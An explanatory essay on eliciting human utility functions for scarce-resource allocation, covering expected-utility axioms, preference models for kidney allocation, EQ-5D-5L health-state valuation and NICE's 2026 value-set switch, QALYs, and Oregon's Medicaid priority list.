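# Eliciting human utility functions for ethically sensitive allocation decisions

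## What a utility function is and what an allocation needs from it

Eliciting a utility function means asking a person which outcomes are better or worse and using the answers to work out a rule that gives every outcome a number. Health economists do this to value treatments, and computer scientists do it to give software that advises on scarce resources some statement of what people want. Donor organs are a standard case because too few are available. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, most of them needing a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), and US hospitals performed just over 49,000 transplants of all kinds in 2025.

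Suppose one kidney becomes available and two patients could use it. Patient A would gain 15 years of life from the transplant and has waited 2 years. Patient B would gain 10 years and has waited 6. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which online participants made choices like this between two fictional patients, based on a few facts about each. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years and had waited 5, while the second would gain 20 and had waited 3. The two also differed in elderly dependents, expected working hours and weight. The answers split 52.9% to 47.1% in favor of the first patient.

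An outcome is whatever a choice brings about, such as patient A getting the kidney while patient B goes on waiting. A preference is a judgment that one outcome is better than another. Some economists use the word only for what a person actually chooses, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers mean the judgment behind the choice. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person judges better. Elicitation means learning that function from the person's answers.

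An allocation policy is the rule a whole system uses to decide who receives a scarce resource. In the US, for example, a national matching system lists the candidates for each donated organ in order of priority, and the rule that sets the order is a policy. It operates whether or not anyone has written down a utility function for judging its results.

### Order and distance

At minimum, a utility function ranks outcomes. If someone thinks B should have the kidney, any two numbers will work as long as B's is higher, such as 2 and 1 or 1,000 and 1. A function that only ranks outcomes is called ordinal, and it is all an allocation needs to choose between two certain outcomes.

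Ordinal utilities, which only rank outcomes, are not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Transplants can fail, and a policy that covers thousands of patients can only offer probabilities, so comparing policies requires averaging utilities, and averages of ordinal numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two coin tosses, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Relabeling the 5 as a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second toss's average to 5, which puts it ahead of the first.

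In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, as well as their order. Researchers usually measure the gaps by offering people gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took up in 1944. For example, a transplant might give a patient no extra years, 10 years or 20. The researcher assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The person then compares 10 years for certain with a gamble that gives 20 years with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, and the researcher adjusts *p* until the two seem equally good. If that happens at *p* = 3/4, then 10 years has a utility of 0.75, because the gamble's average utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. For this person, the step from nothing to 10 years is worth three times the step from 10 to 20.

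The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the worst outcome were scored 1 and the best 5, then 10 years would score 4, still three quarters of the way up. Each new score is four times the old one plus one, and the scores describe the same preferences. Any other positive multiplier and any other constant would also preserve the preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another on such a scale is therefore meaningless. Comparing one person's scores with another's requires further assumptions, which becomes a problem when the aim is to combine many people's functions.

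### The four axioms

All of this assumes that people judge gambles by their average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

Completeness means that a person facing any two options, including gambles, either prefers one or finds them equally good. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this. Transitivity means that someone who finds C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, also finds C at least as good as A. Continuity means that if B is better than A but worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble between B and any third option is at least as good as the same gamble with A in place of B.

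If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function *u* such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k),$$

where gamble *L* leads to outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$. The converse also holds: anyone who ranks gambles in this way satisfies the axioms. And *u* is unique apart from its zero and its unit.

The theorem is a strong result about the form of preferences, but it doesn't restrict what people value. Someone who considers only life years and someone who considers only time on the waiting list can both satisfy the axioms without doing any mental arithmetic. The theorem gives no reason to think that either has the right view about how to allocate kidneys.

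Critics also dispute the axioms. The best-known defense of transitivity is the money pump argument, in which someone with cyclical preferences trades A for B, trades B for C, and then pays to swap C for A, ending up with A again but less money. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

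Independence is the axiom that people most famously break. In one version of Maurice Allais's 1953 puzzle, one of 100 tickets is drawn. The first option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66, and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Both options changed in the same way, so the switch violates independence, and no utility function over these prizes fits both choices. Whether such people are irrational is still disputed, but anyone who elicits utilities with gambles should expect some respondents to choose this way.

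### When attributes add up

Survey-takers see patients as lists of attributes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used eight, among them child dependents, life years gained, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. If each took only three values there would be 6,561 possible patients, far too many to score one at a time. The usual way out is a linear utility function,

$$u(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

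which multiplies the amount $x_i$ of each attribute by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results. Eight attributes then need eight numbers. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, call linear models the canonical representation for preferences over several attributes. They also give a reason for wanting some such structure: if utility functions can take any shape at all, so long as more of each good thing is never worse, then finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

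*Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, sets out when a person's utility can be calculated by adding a separate score for each attribute. When outcomes are certain and have three or more attributes, the main condition is that the trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. When chance is involved, the sum requires a stricter condition, additive independence. Suppose a coin toss decides what sort of patient receives a kidney. With the first coin, heads brings a patient who gains 15 years and has waited 6, and tails brings one who gains 5 and has waited 1. With the second coin, heads brings a patient who gains 15 years and has waited 1, and tails brings one who gains 5 and has waited 6. Each attribute, taken alone, has the same chances under both coins, and additive independence holds only if the person is indifferent between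 them. Someone who dreads the kidney going to a patient with neither a long wait nor much to gain will prefer the second coin, so no sum of separate scores for years gained and time waited can represent that person's preferences.

A milder condition may still hold. Perhaps the person's attitude to gambles over life years is the same at every waiting time, and the other way round as well. Keeney and Raiffa showed that the function then needs just one extra term, a product:

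$$u(x_1,x_2) = k_1u_1(x_1) + k_2u_2(x_2) + k_3\,u_1(x_1)u_2(x_2).$$

For the person who prefers the second coin, $k_3$ is negative. If $k_3$ is zero, the attributes add.

An additive utility function can still be nonlinear, because each $u_i$ may curve. A linear function needs every $u_i$ to be a straight line, so that the twentieth year of life counts for as much as the first. The person who put 10 years at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 20 years can have an additive utility function but not a linear one.

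Actual allocation scores have the same structure. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the US system. Its *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) explains that a rating scale sets how much preference candidates get within each attribute, a weight reflects how much the attribute matters, and the two together produce a composite score. OPTN already allocates lungs by such a score. In its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, expected survival on the waiting list carries 25% of the available points, expected survival after transplant another 25%, and the candidate's biology (how hard it is to find a compatible donor) 15%. OPTN's revised score lowers these to 23.61%, 23.61% and 14.17%. Because all three shrink by the same proportion, the trade-offs among them don't change.

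The kidney score was still a plan in January 2025, but its details show both ways in which a plain linear formula can fall short. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes a nonlinear draft scale for distance. It gives full points out to 50 nautical miles, falls gently to 85% of them at 250 and steeply to 25% at 500, and has a long tail after that. The committee also considered "donor modifiers", which change an attribute's weight according to the kidney on offer. For example, being near the donor hospital would count for more with kidneys that surgeons expect to last less long. The trade-off between distance and waiting time would therefore vary with the kidney.

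### From choices to numbers

People facing a close call do not behave like a formula. They hesitate, and different people go different ways. The logit model allows for this by making the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two utilities:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}.$$

Equal utilities give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

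The Bradley-Terry model is the same model in different notation. It gives each option a positive score *p* and sets the probability of choosing *i* over *j* at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$; substituting $p = e^u$ turns one formula into the other. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with three imaginary patients. Out of 100 people comparing each pair, 63 pick *a* over *b*, 72 pick *a* over *c*, and 58 pick *b* over *c*. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which imply 64, 71 and 59. The fit is not exact because two free numbers have to account for three percentages. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor adds a constant to every utility, which changes no prediction because the zero of the utility scale is arbitrary.

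Returning to patients A and B, suppose that fitting this model to a person's answers gives a weight of 0.10 per life year gained and 0.15 per year waited.

| | Life years gained | Years waited | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 15 × 0.10 = 1.50 | 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 | 1.80 |
| Patient B | 10 × 0.10 = 1.00 | 6 × 0.15 = 0.90 | 1.90 |

B scores 0.1 higher than A, so the model predicts that the person will choose B about 52% of the time. Under these weights, a year of waiting counts as much as a year and a half of life. If A had waited 2 years and 8 months instead of 2 years, the scores would be equal.

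The size of the weights is harder to interpret. Doubling both weights raises the scores to 3.6 and 3.8. B still scores higher and the trade-off is the same, but the predicted share for B rises to 55%. Multiplying the original weights by ten raises it to 73%. Large fitted weights may therefore belong to someone who cares a great deal about these attributes or to someone who merely answers very consistently, and we can't tell which from choices alone.

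Before anyone uses a fitted utility function to allocate kidneys, they need to know what it assigns values to, whose preferences it represents, and what they may do with it.

The weights above score patients. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses means with ends, and instead ask people about the results of a whole policy, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant. A utility function over a person's own health would be different from both, because what people want for themselves may not match what they think is right between strangers.

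Freedman and colleagues estimated a single utility function for all their respondents by pooling their answers into one set of scores. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) objects that this assumes people's preferences are similar enough for one function to capture. A pooled figure of 52% in favor of one option could come from respondents who are all almost evenly torn, or from two camps of nearly equal size that are each quite certain of opposite choices.

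People are most tempted to read too much into utility scores when using them to make allocations. In Freedman and colleagues' survey, the top profile, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The scores reflect how reliably people chose each profile, and Freedman and colleagues warn that they don't make saving the first patient more than four times as important. They used the scores only to break ties between sets of matches that gave kidneys to the same number of patients, because they had never asked anyone to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another.

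## Measuring how good or bad a state of health is

Freedman and colleagues' patient scores could break ties, but they gave no way to weigh a large benefit for one patient against small benefits for several. Health economists need numbers that allow such comparisons, because a health service with a fixed budget may have to choose between a drug that adds a few months to the lives of people with cancer and one that clears up psoriasis. Economists get these numbers by valuing states of health instead of patients. A health-state utility places a state on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0, and a state that someone considers worse than being dead gets a negative number. Fixing those two points sets the scale's zero and unit, which are otherwise arbitrary.

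### Rating, gambling and trading time

Suppose a researcher wants to know how bad someone thinks chronic back pain is. The quickest method is the visual analogue scale, a line on which the person marks how good a state is. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) describes a common version, a vertical scale from 0 for the worst health imaginable to 100 for the best. If the person also marks where being dead belongs, the researcher can convert the marks to utilities. For example, if the person puts back pain at 70, being dead at 10 and full health at 100, the utility of back pain is (70 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.67.

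Marking a line doesn't require the person to give anything up, though. Someone who puts back pain at 70 hasn't shown what they would sacrifice to be rid of it, and may only feel that 70 is a fairly good mark. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat these ratings as a measure of how people see their own health, not as utilities.

The standard gamble applies Ramsey's method of measuring utility to health. The person compares ten years with back pain with a treatment that gives ten years of full health with probability *p* and otherwise kills them immediately. The utility of back pain is the *p* at which the two options seem equally good. Someone who is indifferent at *p* = 0.9 would accept up to a 10% risk of death to escape the pain.

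In a time trade-off, the person gives up years of life instead, and nothing is left to chance. The choice is between ten years with back pain and a shorter life in full health. If eight healthy years seem just as good, the person has given up 2 years out of 10, and the utility is

$$u = \frac{\text{healthy years accepted}}{\text{years in the state}} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8.$$

### Why the methods disagree

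The three methods can give different numbers for the same person, even if that person answers carefully. Ratings measure utility only if equal distances on the line stand for equal differences in value. Standard gambles work only for people who rank gambles by expected utility, and the Allais puzzle suggests that many people don't. Someone who is especially attached to certainty will demand a very high *p* before risking death, so the high utility the researcher records for back pain will partly reflect a dislike of gambling.

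The time trade-off avoids that problem, but it assumes that every year of life counts the same. The person in the earlier example, who gave 10 healthy years a utility of 0.75 on a scale from no extra years to 20, values the first ten years three times as much as the next ten. If they also think that any length of time with back pain is worth three quarters of the same time in full health, 20 years with back pain has a utility of 0.75. In a standard gamble for 20 healthy years, they are indifferent at *p* = 0.75. In a time trade-off, they find 20 years with back pain exactly as good as 10 healthy years, so the researcher records 10/20 = 0.5.

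This person made no mistakes. In the time trade-off they gave up their last years, which they valued least, so they were willing to give up more of them, and back pain looked worse than it did in the gamble. Someone who values later years most, perhaps because they want to see a child grow up, would show the opposite gap. In practice, standard gambles usually produce higher utilities than time trade-offs, as we'd expect if many people dislike risk, value early years more, or both.

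### States worse than dead

Some people would rather die now than spend ten years in constant extreme pain. An ordinary time trade-off can't measure how strongly they prefer death, because they have already given up all ten healthy years. The composite time trade-off gives them more time to trade. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure.

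Every valuation starts with the ordinary comparison between two lives. Life B is ten years in the state being valued, followed by death. Life A is *t* years of full health, and the software adjusts *t* until the person considers the two lives about equally good. The value of the state is *V* = *t*/10, so five years gives 0.5.

If the person prefers even *t* = 0 to Life B, the interviewer moves to a second task. Life B now begins with ten years of full health, which come before the ten years in the bad state, and the person can again give up healthy years in Life A to avoid the bad ones. Suppose they are indifferent when Life A lasts five years. They have accepted five healthy years in place of ten healthy years plus ten in the state, so

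$$5 = 10 + 10V, \qquad V = \frac{5-10}{10} = -0.5.$$

In general *V* = (*t* − 10)/10. The lowest possible value is −1, for someone who would rather die immediately than have ten healthy years followed by ten in the state. Some of these people might have given a lower value, but the interview stops there. This floor causes problems when researchers later fit a formula to the answers.

### Quality-adjusted life years

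Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, are years of life multiplied by the utility of the person's health state during those years. Ten years with back pain at a utility of 0.8 come to 8 QALYs. A treatment that raises the utility to 0.9 for those ten years brings the total to 9, a gain of 1 QALY. Giving someone one extra year in full health, or 15 extra months at a utility of 0.8, also produces 1 QALY.

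Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) combine length and quality of life in one number. To compare treatments by cost, economists divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra QALYs it produces relative to the alternative. A treatment that costs £20,000 more and produces 1 more QALY costs £20,000 per QALY.

Multiplying years by utility assumes, as the time trade-off does, that all years count the same. No single utility fits the preferences of the person in the example above. At a utility of 0.75, 20 years with back pain come to 15 QALYs and 10 healthy years come to 10, although the person finds them equally good. At a utility of 0.5, both come to 10 QALYs, but then the person should accept a treatment with a 50% chance of killing them, which they would refuse.

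In England, these calculations influence which treatments patients can get. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to use. In its *Annual report and accounts*, NICE describes raising its standard threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, and says it recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates. The utilities used in the calculation can determine whether a medicine near the threshold meets it.

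### From a questionnaire to 1,200 interviews

Interviewing the public about every disease would take too long, so researchers describe health in a standard way and value the descriptions. NICE prefers a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. The current version, the EQ-5D-5L, covers five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Patients pick one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. This gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. Each has a five-digit code, where 11111 is full health, 21111 is slight trouble walking with no other problems, and 55555 is the worst state. An older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels and 243 states.

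Patients' answers only describe their health. To turn them into utilities, analysts need a value set, a table with a number for every health state. Those numbers come from members of the general public, who imagine being in different states of health and value them. According to Devlin and colleagues, NICE and similar agencies use the public's values because they believe the views of taxpayers and potential patients should count, not just those of people who are ill now.

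Until 2026 NICE used a value set for the three-level questionnaire, based on interviews from the early 1990s. Devlin and colleagues produced a replacement for England, usually known as the 2018 value set, using the five-level version. Their interviewers visited 996 people at home, and each person did ten time trade-offs and seven pairwise comparisons between health states.

NICE didn't use the 2018 EQ-5D-5L value set for England. The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review, *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020), which reported serious problems in the participants' answers. One health state is plainly worse than another if it is worse on at least one dimension and no better on the rest. Anyone who values the worse state higher, or sometimes the same, has probably misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention. After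 the 2018 team had removed the people with the worst data, 47% of those left were inconsistent in this way on more than a fifth of their valuations, compared with 24% in the 1990s study. In the original data, two thirds of participants valued at least one other state no higher than 55555, the worst state.

Some inconsistency is normal, because people value the states in random order, learn as they go, and get tired. But the reviewers also found that a person's answers depended on their previous ones, which suggested to them that people were repeating themselves. Participants who said they found the time trade-offs difficult gave fewer problematic answers than the rest. The reviewers' best explanation was that these participants took the task seriously.

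The interviews that replaced this data took place between January and September 2023. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, report 1,200 of them, 1,102 by video and 98 in person, with a sample that matched the UK population on age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Between them the participants valued 102 states, ten each. The team's protocol, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (2023), sets out how the interviews were to go:

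1. The participant fills in the EQ-5D-5L about their own health, to get used to the wording.
2. They practice by valuing life in a wheelchair and then a better or worse state, so that they see both forms of the time trade-off. Three more practice states follow.
3. They value ten states.
4. The interviewer shows them how their answers rank the ten states, and asks which values they would now reconsider. The researchers leave those values out.

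The team also checked the interviewers every week. They flagged an interview if, for example, the ten valuations took less than five minutes, the interviewer skipped the explanation of states worse than dead, or the participant valued 55555 at least 0.5 above their lowest-valued state. If 40% or more of an interviewer's interviews were flagged, the team would discard that interviewer's data and retrain them. The team planned to use about 13 interviewers, each doing around 100 interviews, compared with 48 interviewers in the 2018 study.

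### Fitting the value set

The 102 states in the interviews are only about 3% of the 3,125, so most of the published values are predictions. The researchers make them with an additive utility function. A state starts at 1 and loses a certain amount for each problem:

$$V = 1 - (d_{\text{mobility}} + d_{\text{self-care}} + d_{\text{activities}} + d_{\text{pain}} + d_{\text{anxiety}}).$$

Each *d* is zero for no problems and has its own number for each of the four other levels, so the model estimates 5 × 4 = 20 numbers. The steps between levels can differ in size, so going from moderate to severe pain can lower the value of a state far more than going from slight to moderate. But the model assumes that severe pain lowers the value by the same amount for someone who is otherwise well as for someone who is also depressed. The protocol responded to critics of this assumption that allowing for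 every possible interaction would require people to value an unmanageable number of states.

Rowen and colleagues estimated the 20 numbers with a random-effects Tobit model. Its two parts deal with two features of the answers. Some people are reluctant to give up any years and so value every state highly, while others trade years away freely. The random effect gives each person a constant $a_i$ of their own to absorb this:

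$$v^*_{ij} = V_j + a_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $V_j$ is the value of state *j* for the population, $e_{ij}$ is random variation, and $v^*_{ij}$ is the value person *i* actually places on the state. The interview doesn't allow answers below −1, and the Tobit part of the model accounts for this. When $v^*_{ij}$ is above −1, it equals the person's answer. An answer of exactly −1 means only that $v^*_{ij}$ is −1 or lower. This lowers the estimates for very bad states, because some people who answered −1 may have wanted to go lower.

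The 2018 team applied the same reasoning at the top of the scale, which Hernandez Alava and colleagues argue was a mistake. Suppose half the participants value a mild problem at 1, the value of full health, and the other half at 0.9, for an average of 0.95. If the model counts every answer of 1 as "1 or more", it can place half the participants' values above 1, which raises its estimate above 0.95. No one can value a state above full health, so the reviewers concluded that the 2018 set systematically overvalued mild states.

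The reviewers also criticized the statistics. The 2018 model combined time trade-offs with pairwise comparisons. The comparisons show which state people prefer but not how either state compares with being dead, so the model had to rescale one kind of answer to match the other. It also sorted people into three hidden groups in a way that let several different sets of estimates fit the data equally well. When the reviewers fixed that and ran the estimation for much longer, it still didn't settle on stable values.

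van Hout, Mulhern and Feng (2020), replying with other members of the 2018 team, called many of these criticisms misleading or irrelevant and defended their model as suited to the data. Fiebig (2019), in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L*, which NICE had asked for, thought the two sides would need to find a middle ground and noted that some of the criticisms weren't specific to England. The complaint about answer quality seems to me the harder one to dismiss, since no model can recover preferences that people never expressed. NICE's own reasons for turning down the value set covered both the data and the modeling.

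The replacement study used only time trade-offs and did not assume that people who gave a value of 1 might have wanted to go higher. An independent quality control team checked the data at five points. The EuroQol Research Foundation, which licenses the questionnaire, paid for the study, but its steering group included Charles Manski, an economist who had advised NICE on the 2018 set.

To see how much difference this made, Cheng and colleagues used both value sets to score the same 7,169 people from a 2017 health survey. Each person's questionnaire answers stayed the same, so any difference in scores comes from the value sets.

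| | 2018 England set | 2026 UK set |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the worst state, 55555 | −0.285 | −0.567 |
| Average, all respondents | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Average, people in very bad health | 0.313 | 0.243 |

The choice of set hardly matters for the population as a whole, but for the 159 people who described their health as very bad, the gap is 0.07. Over ten years that is 0.7 QALYs per person, and curing them would count for that much more under the 2026 set. Most of the gap for people with severe problems comes from pain. Cheng and colleagues can't separate the effects of better interviews, a different model and a different sample of people. The 2026 set has better data behind it, but they point out that there is no outside standard to show which set is more accurate.

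### What changed when NICE switched

NICE adopted the new value set on August 27, 2026. Its *Case for adopting the new UK EQ-5D-5L value set* argues that the old set no longer reflects what people in the UK care about, and that methods have improved since the 1990s. According to the Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, the new set gives relatively more weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities, and relatively less to mobility and self-care, while pain still matters most. The same article cautions that some of this shift may come from the new questionnaire and interview method rather than from a change in people's preferences.

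To find out what the switch would do, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, went back to 39 decisions that NICE had published between 2016 and 2024. They took the economic model behind each decision, converted its utilities to the new scale and left everything else alone. For the conversion they used a survey in which 50,000 people had filled in both versions of the questionnaire. NICE's *Impact of adopting the EQ-5D-5L value set* gives the median changes:

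| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Not cancer, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Not cancer, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The medicines in the bottom row treat conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis, psoriasis and hair loss. Their cost per QALY rises a lot because the number of QALYs falls. If the same money buys 37% fewer QALYs, each one costs 1/0.63 = 1.59 times as much.

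The switch had such large effects because it changed where states lie on the scale, even though the scale's length barely changed. The old scale ran from −0.594 to 1, and the new one runs from −0.567 to 1. The average across all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Bad states rose a good deal, while mild ones, already near the top, rose less, so the gap between bad and mild states shrank.

This is partly because the old formula subtracted 0.269 from any state with an extreme problem on any dimension, in addition to the amount for the problem itself. Biz and colleagues count 211 of the 243 states as having this penalty, and all but one of those 211 scored below 0.5. A treatment that even partly relieved a patient's only extreme problem removed the whole 0.269 penalty.

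The value of improving someone's health is the difference between the scores of two health states. The value of keeping someone alive is the difference between their state's score and the score for being dead, which stays at zero. When the states' scores rise and the gap between them narrows, improvements count for less and extra years of life count for more. Suppose the score for a poor state rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and the score for a better one rises from 0.80 to 0.84. Moving someone from the poor state to the better one for a year then counts for 0.14 instead of 0.20, while an extra year of life in the poor state counts for 0.70 instead of 0.60.

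| | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Drug that moves a patient from the poor state to the better one for 10 years | 2.0 QALYs | 1.4 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY, if the drug costs £40,000 | £20,000 | £28,600 |
| Drug that adds 2 years in the poor state | 1.2 QALYs | 1.4 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY, if the drug costs £42,000 | £35,000 | £30,000 |

The drug that improves health was by far the better buy under the old values, but the two drugs are nearly equal under the new ones, even though neither drug's effect on patients has changed.

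For medicines that both extend life and improve its quality, the cost per QALY can rise or fall, depending on how much of the benefit comes from extra years. It fell in seven of the 11 decisions about life-extending medicines outside cancer and rose in the other four.

These estimates come from past decisions and don't show how many patients will gain or lose a treatment. NICE warns that the 59% figure comes from only 11 results and won't apply to every treatment that improves quality of life. Most of the medicines in that group produced very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could lower their cost per QALY a lot. Based on confidential price data, NICE expects no significant harm to patients' access. But Lamb (2026), writing for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the association reviewed 71 appraisals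 and concluded that patients could lose some medicines or have restricted access to them. The association's members have an interest in the answer because they would have to cut prices. A medicine that now produces 37% fewer QALYs would have to reduce its extra cost by 37% to keep its old cost per QALY.

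## Why people's own utilities do not settle who should be treated

Someone who would give up two of their next ten years to be rid of back pain may still think that a health service should save every life it can before it spends anything on treating back pain. The first is a personal preference, about the person's own life or health, while the second is an allocation preference, about how to divide a scarce resource among other people. The interviews behind NICE's value set ask only about personal preferences, yet NICE uses the results to decide which treatments other people can have.

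The economist John Harsanyi drew this distinction in work begun in the 1950s. Heath (1988) describes his view that each person has both personal and moral preferences. People form moral preferences when they set their own position aside and consider everyone impartially. Harsanyi thought that moral preferences should be built from personal ones. *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes his view that when we judge what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* discusses his argument that a rational person's moral preferences rank societies by the average of everyone's utilities.

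His test of impartiality was to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected. Suppose one person has a fatal illness, ten others have a condition whose utility is 0.9, and there is enough money either to save the one or to cure the ten. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 11 has a 1/11 chance of gaining 1 if the money saves the life, and a 10/11 chance of gaining 0.1 if it pays for the cures. The expected gain is 1/11 either way, so this person should be indifferent.

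### Ten cures against one life

Cost-per-QALY calculations reach the same conclusion without the thought experiment:

1. The utility of a health state shows how much a person gains from a cure. At 0.9, the gain is 0.1.
2. Gains to different people add up.
3. It doesn't matter which people get them.
4. Curing ten people is therefore worth as much as saving one life, provided that all the effects last equally long.

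Answers about people's own health can show only how large each gain is, and even there they can mislead. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, describe a survey about a ganglion cyst, a pea-sized bump on the hand that doesn't limit any activity and hurts mildly about once a month. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health), people rated life with the cyst at 92 on average. Taken literally, this rating implies that removing 13 cysts would do more good than saving a life. A person who valued life with the cyst at 92 would also give up almost ten months of a ten-year life to avoid it, which is hard to believe. Baron and Ubel think rating scales exaggerate small harms. People gave lower ratings of benefit when they were first asked whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death.

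Better questions might fix that problem, but they can't show that gains to different people can be added together. The health scale gives everyone the same distance from being dead to full health, whether they love life or barely care for it. A public service has a good moral reason to treat people as equals in this way, but that reason doesn't come from anything measured in an interview. Trades within a life also differ from trades between lives. Someone who gives up two years of life to escape back pain gets the relief in return, but if a health service cures ten people's back pain instead of saving a life, the person who dies gets nothing.

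Defenders of adding up utilities can reply that people accept such trades all the time when they don't know who will lose. Harsanyi's thought experiment extends that reasoning to every allocation, but the ignorance it relies on is imaginary. A patient who already has the fatal illness no longer has a 10/11 chance of needing only the minor cure, and someone may reasonably think that an allocation has to be justifiable to that patient.

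The easiest claim to doubt is that it doesn't matter who receives a gain in utility. Raising one person's utility from 0.2 to 0.3 is the same size of gain as raising another's from 0.9 to 1, but many people would help the sicker person first. We can't tell from either patient's utilities whether that is right.

### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to run a public insurance program on this reasoning. In 1987 its legislature stopped paying for some organ transplants under Medicaid, the US program for people on low incomes, and moved the money to prenatal care. That December a seven-year-old, Coby Howard, died after Medicaid would not cover a bone marrow transplant. *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes how the case helped push the state into a public debate about rationing. A 1989 law set up a commission to rank health services by importance.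 The legislature would then decide how far down the list the budget could go, and Medicaid would cover the services up to that point.

The commission began with a formula for the cost of a QALY:

$$\frac{C}{NB \times D}$$

Here *C* is the cost of treatment, *NB* is the net benefit (the average improvement in quality of life), and *D* is the number of years the benefit lasts. Clinicians estimated how patients would be doing five years later with and without treatment. The utilities came from a telephone survey of 1,001 residents, who imagined having various symptoms and limitations permanently and rated each from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).

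In a 1992 report, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment analyzed the case of surgery for chronic middle-ear infection. Terdal (2024) submitted that report to Oregon's legislators in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

| State after five years | Utility | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |
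| Trouble thinking clearly, limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| **Average utility** | | **0.721** | **0.962** |

The net benefit is 0.962 − 0.721 = 0.241. Over 69 years, that comes to 16.63 QALYs, so a cost of $1,500 works out to about $90 per QALY.

The commission produced its first list in May 1990 and abandoned it almost at once. The list ranked surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, both potentially fatal conditions, at about the same level as dental caps. This was possible because the formula compares one operation with as many caps as the same money will buy. In their later experiments, Baron and Ubel used costs of $10,000 for an appendectomy and $500 for a cap. At those prices, the two rank equally if one appendectomy does as much good as 20 caps.

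DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the result conflicted with the judgment of every member of the commission. They concluded that a cost-utility analysis can show the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

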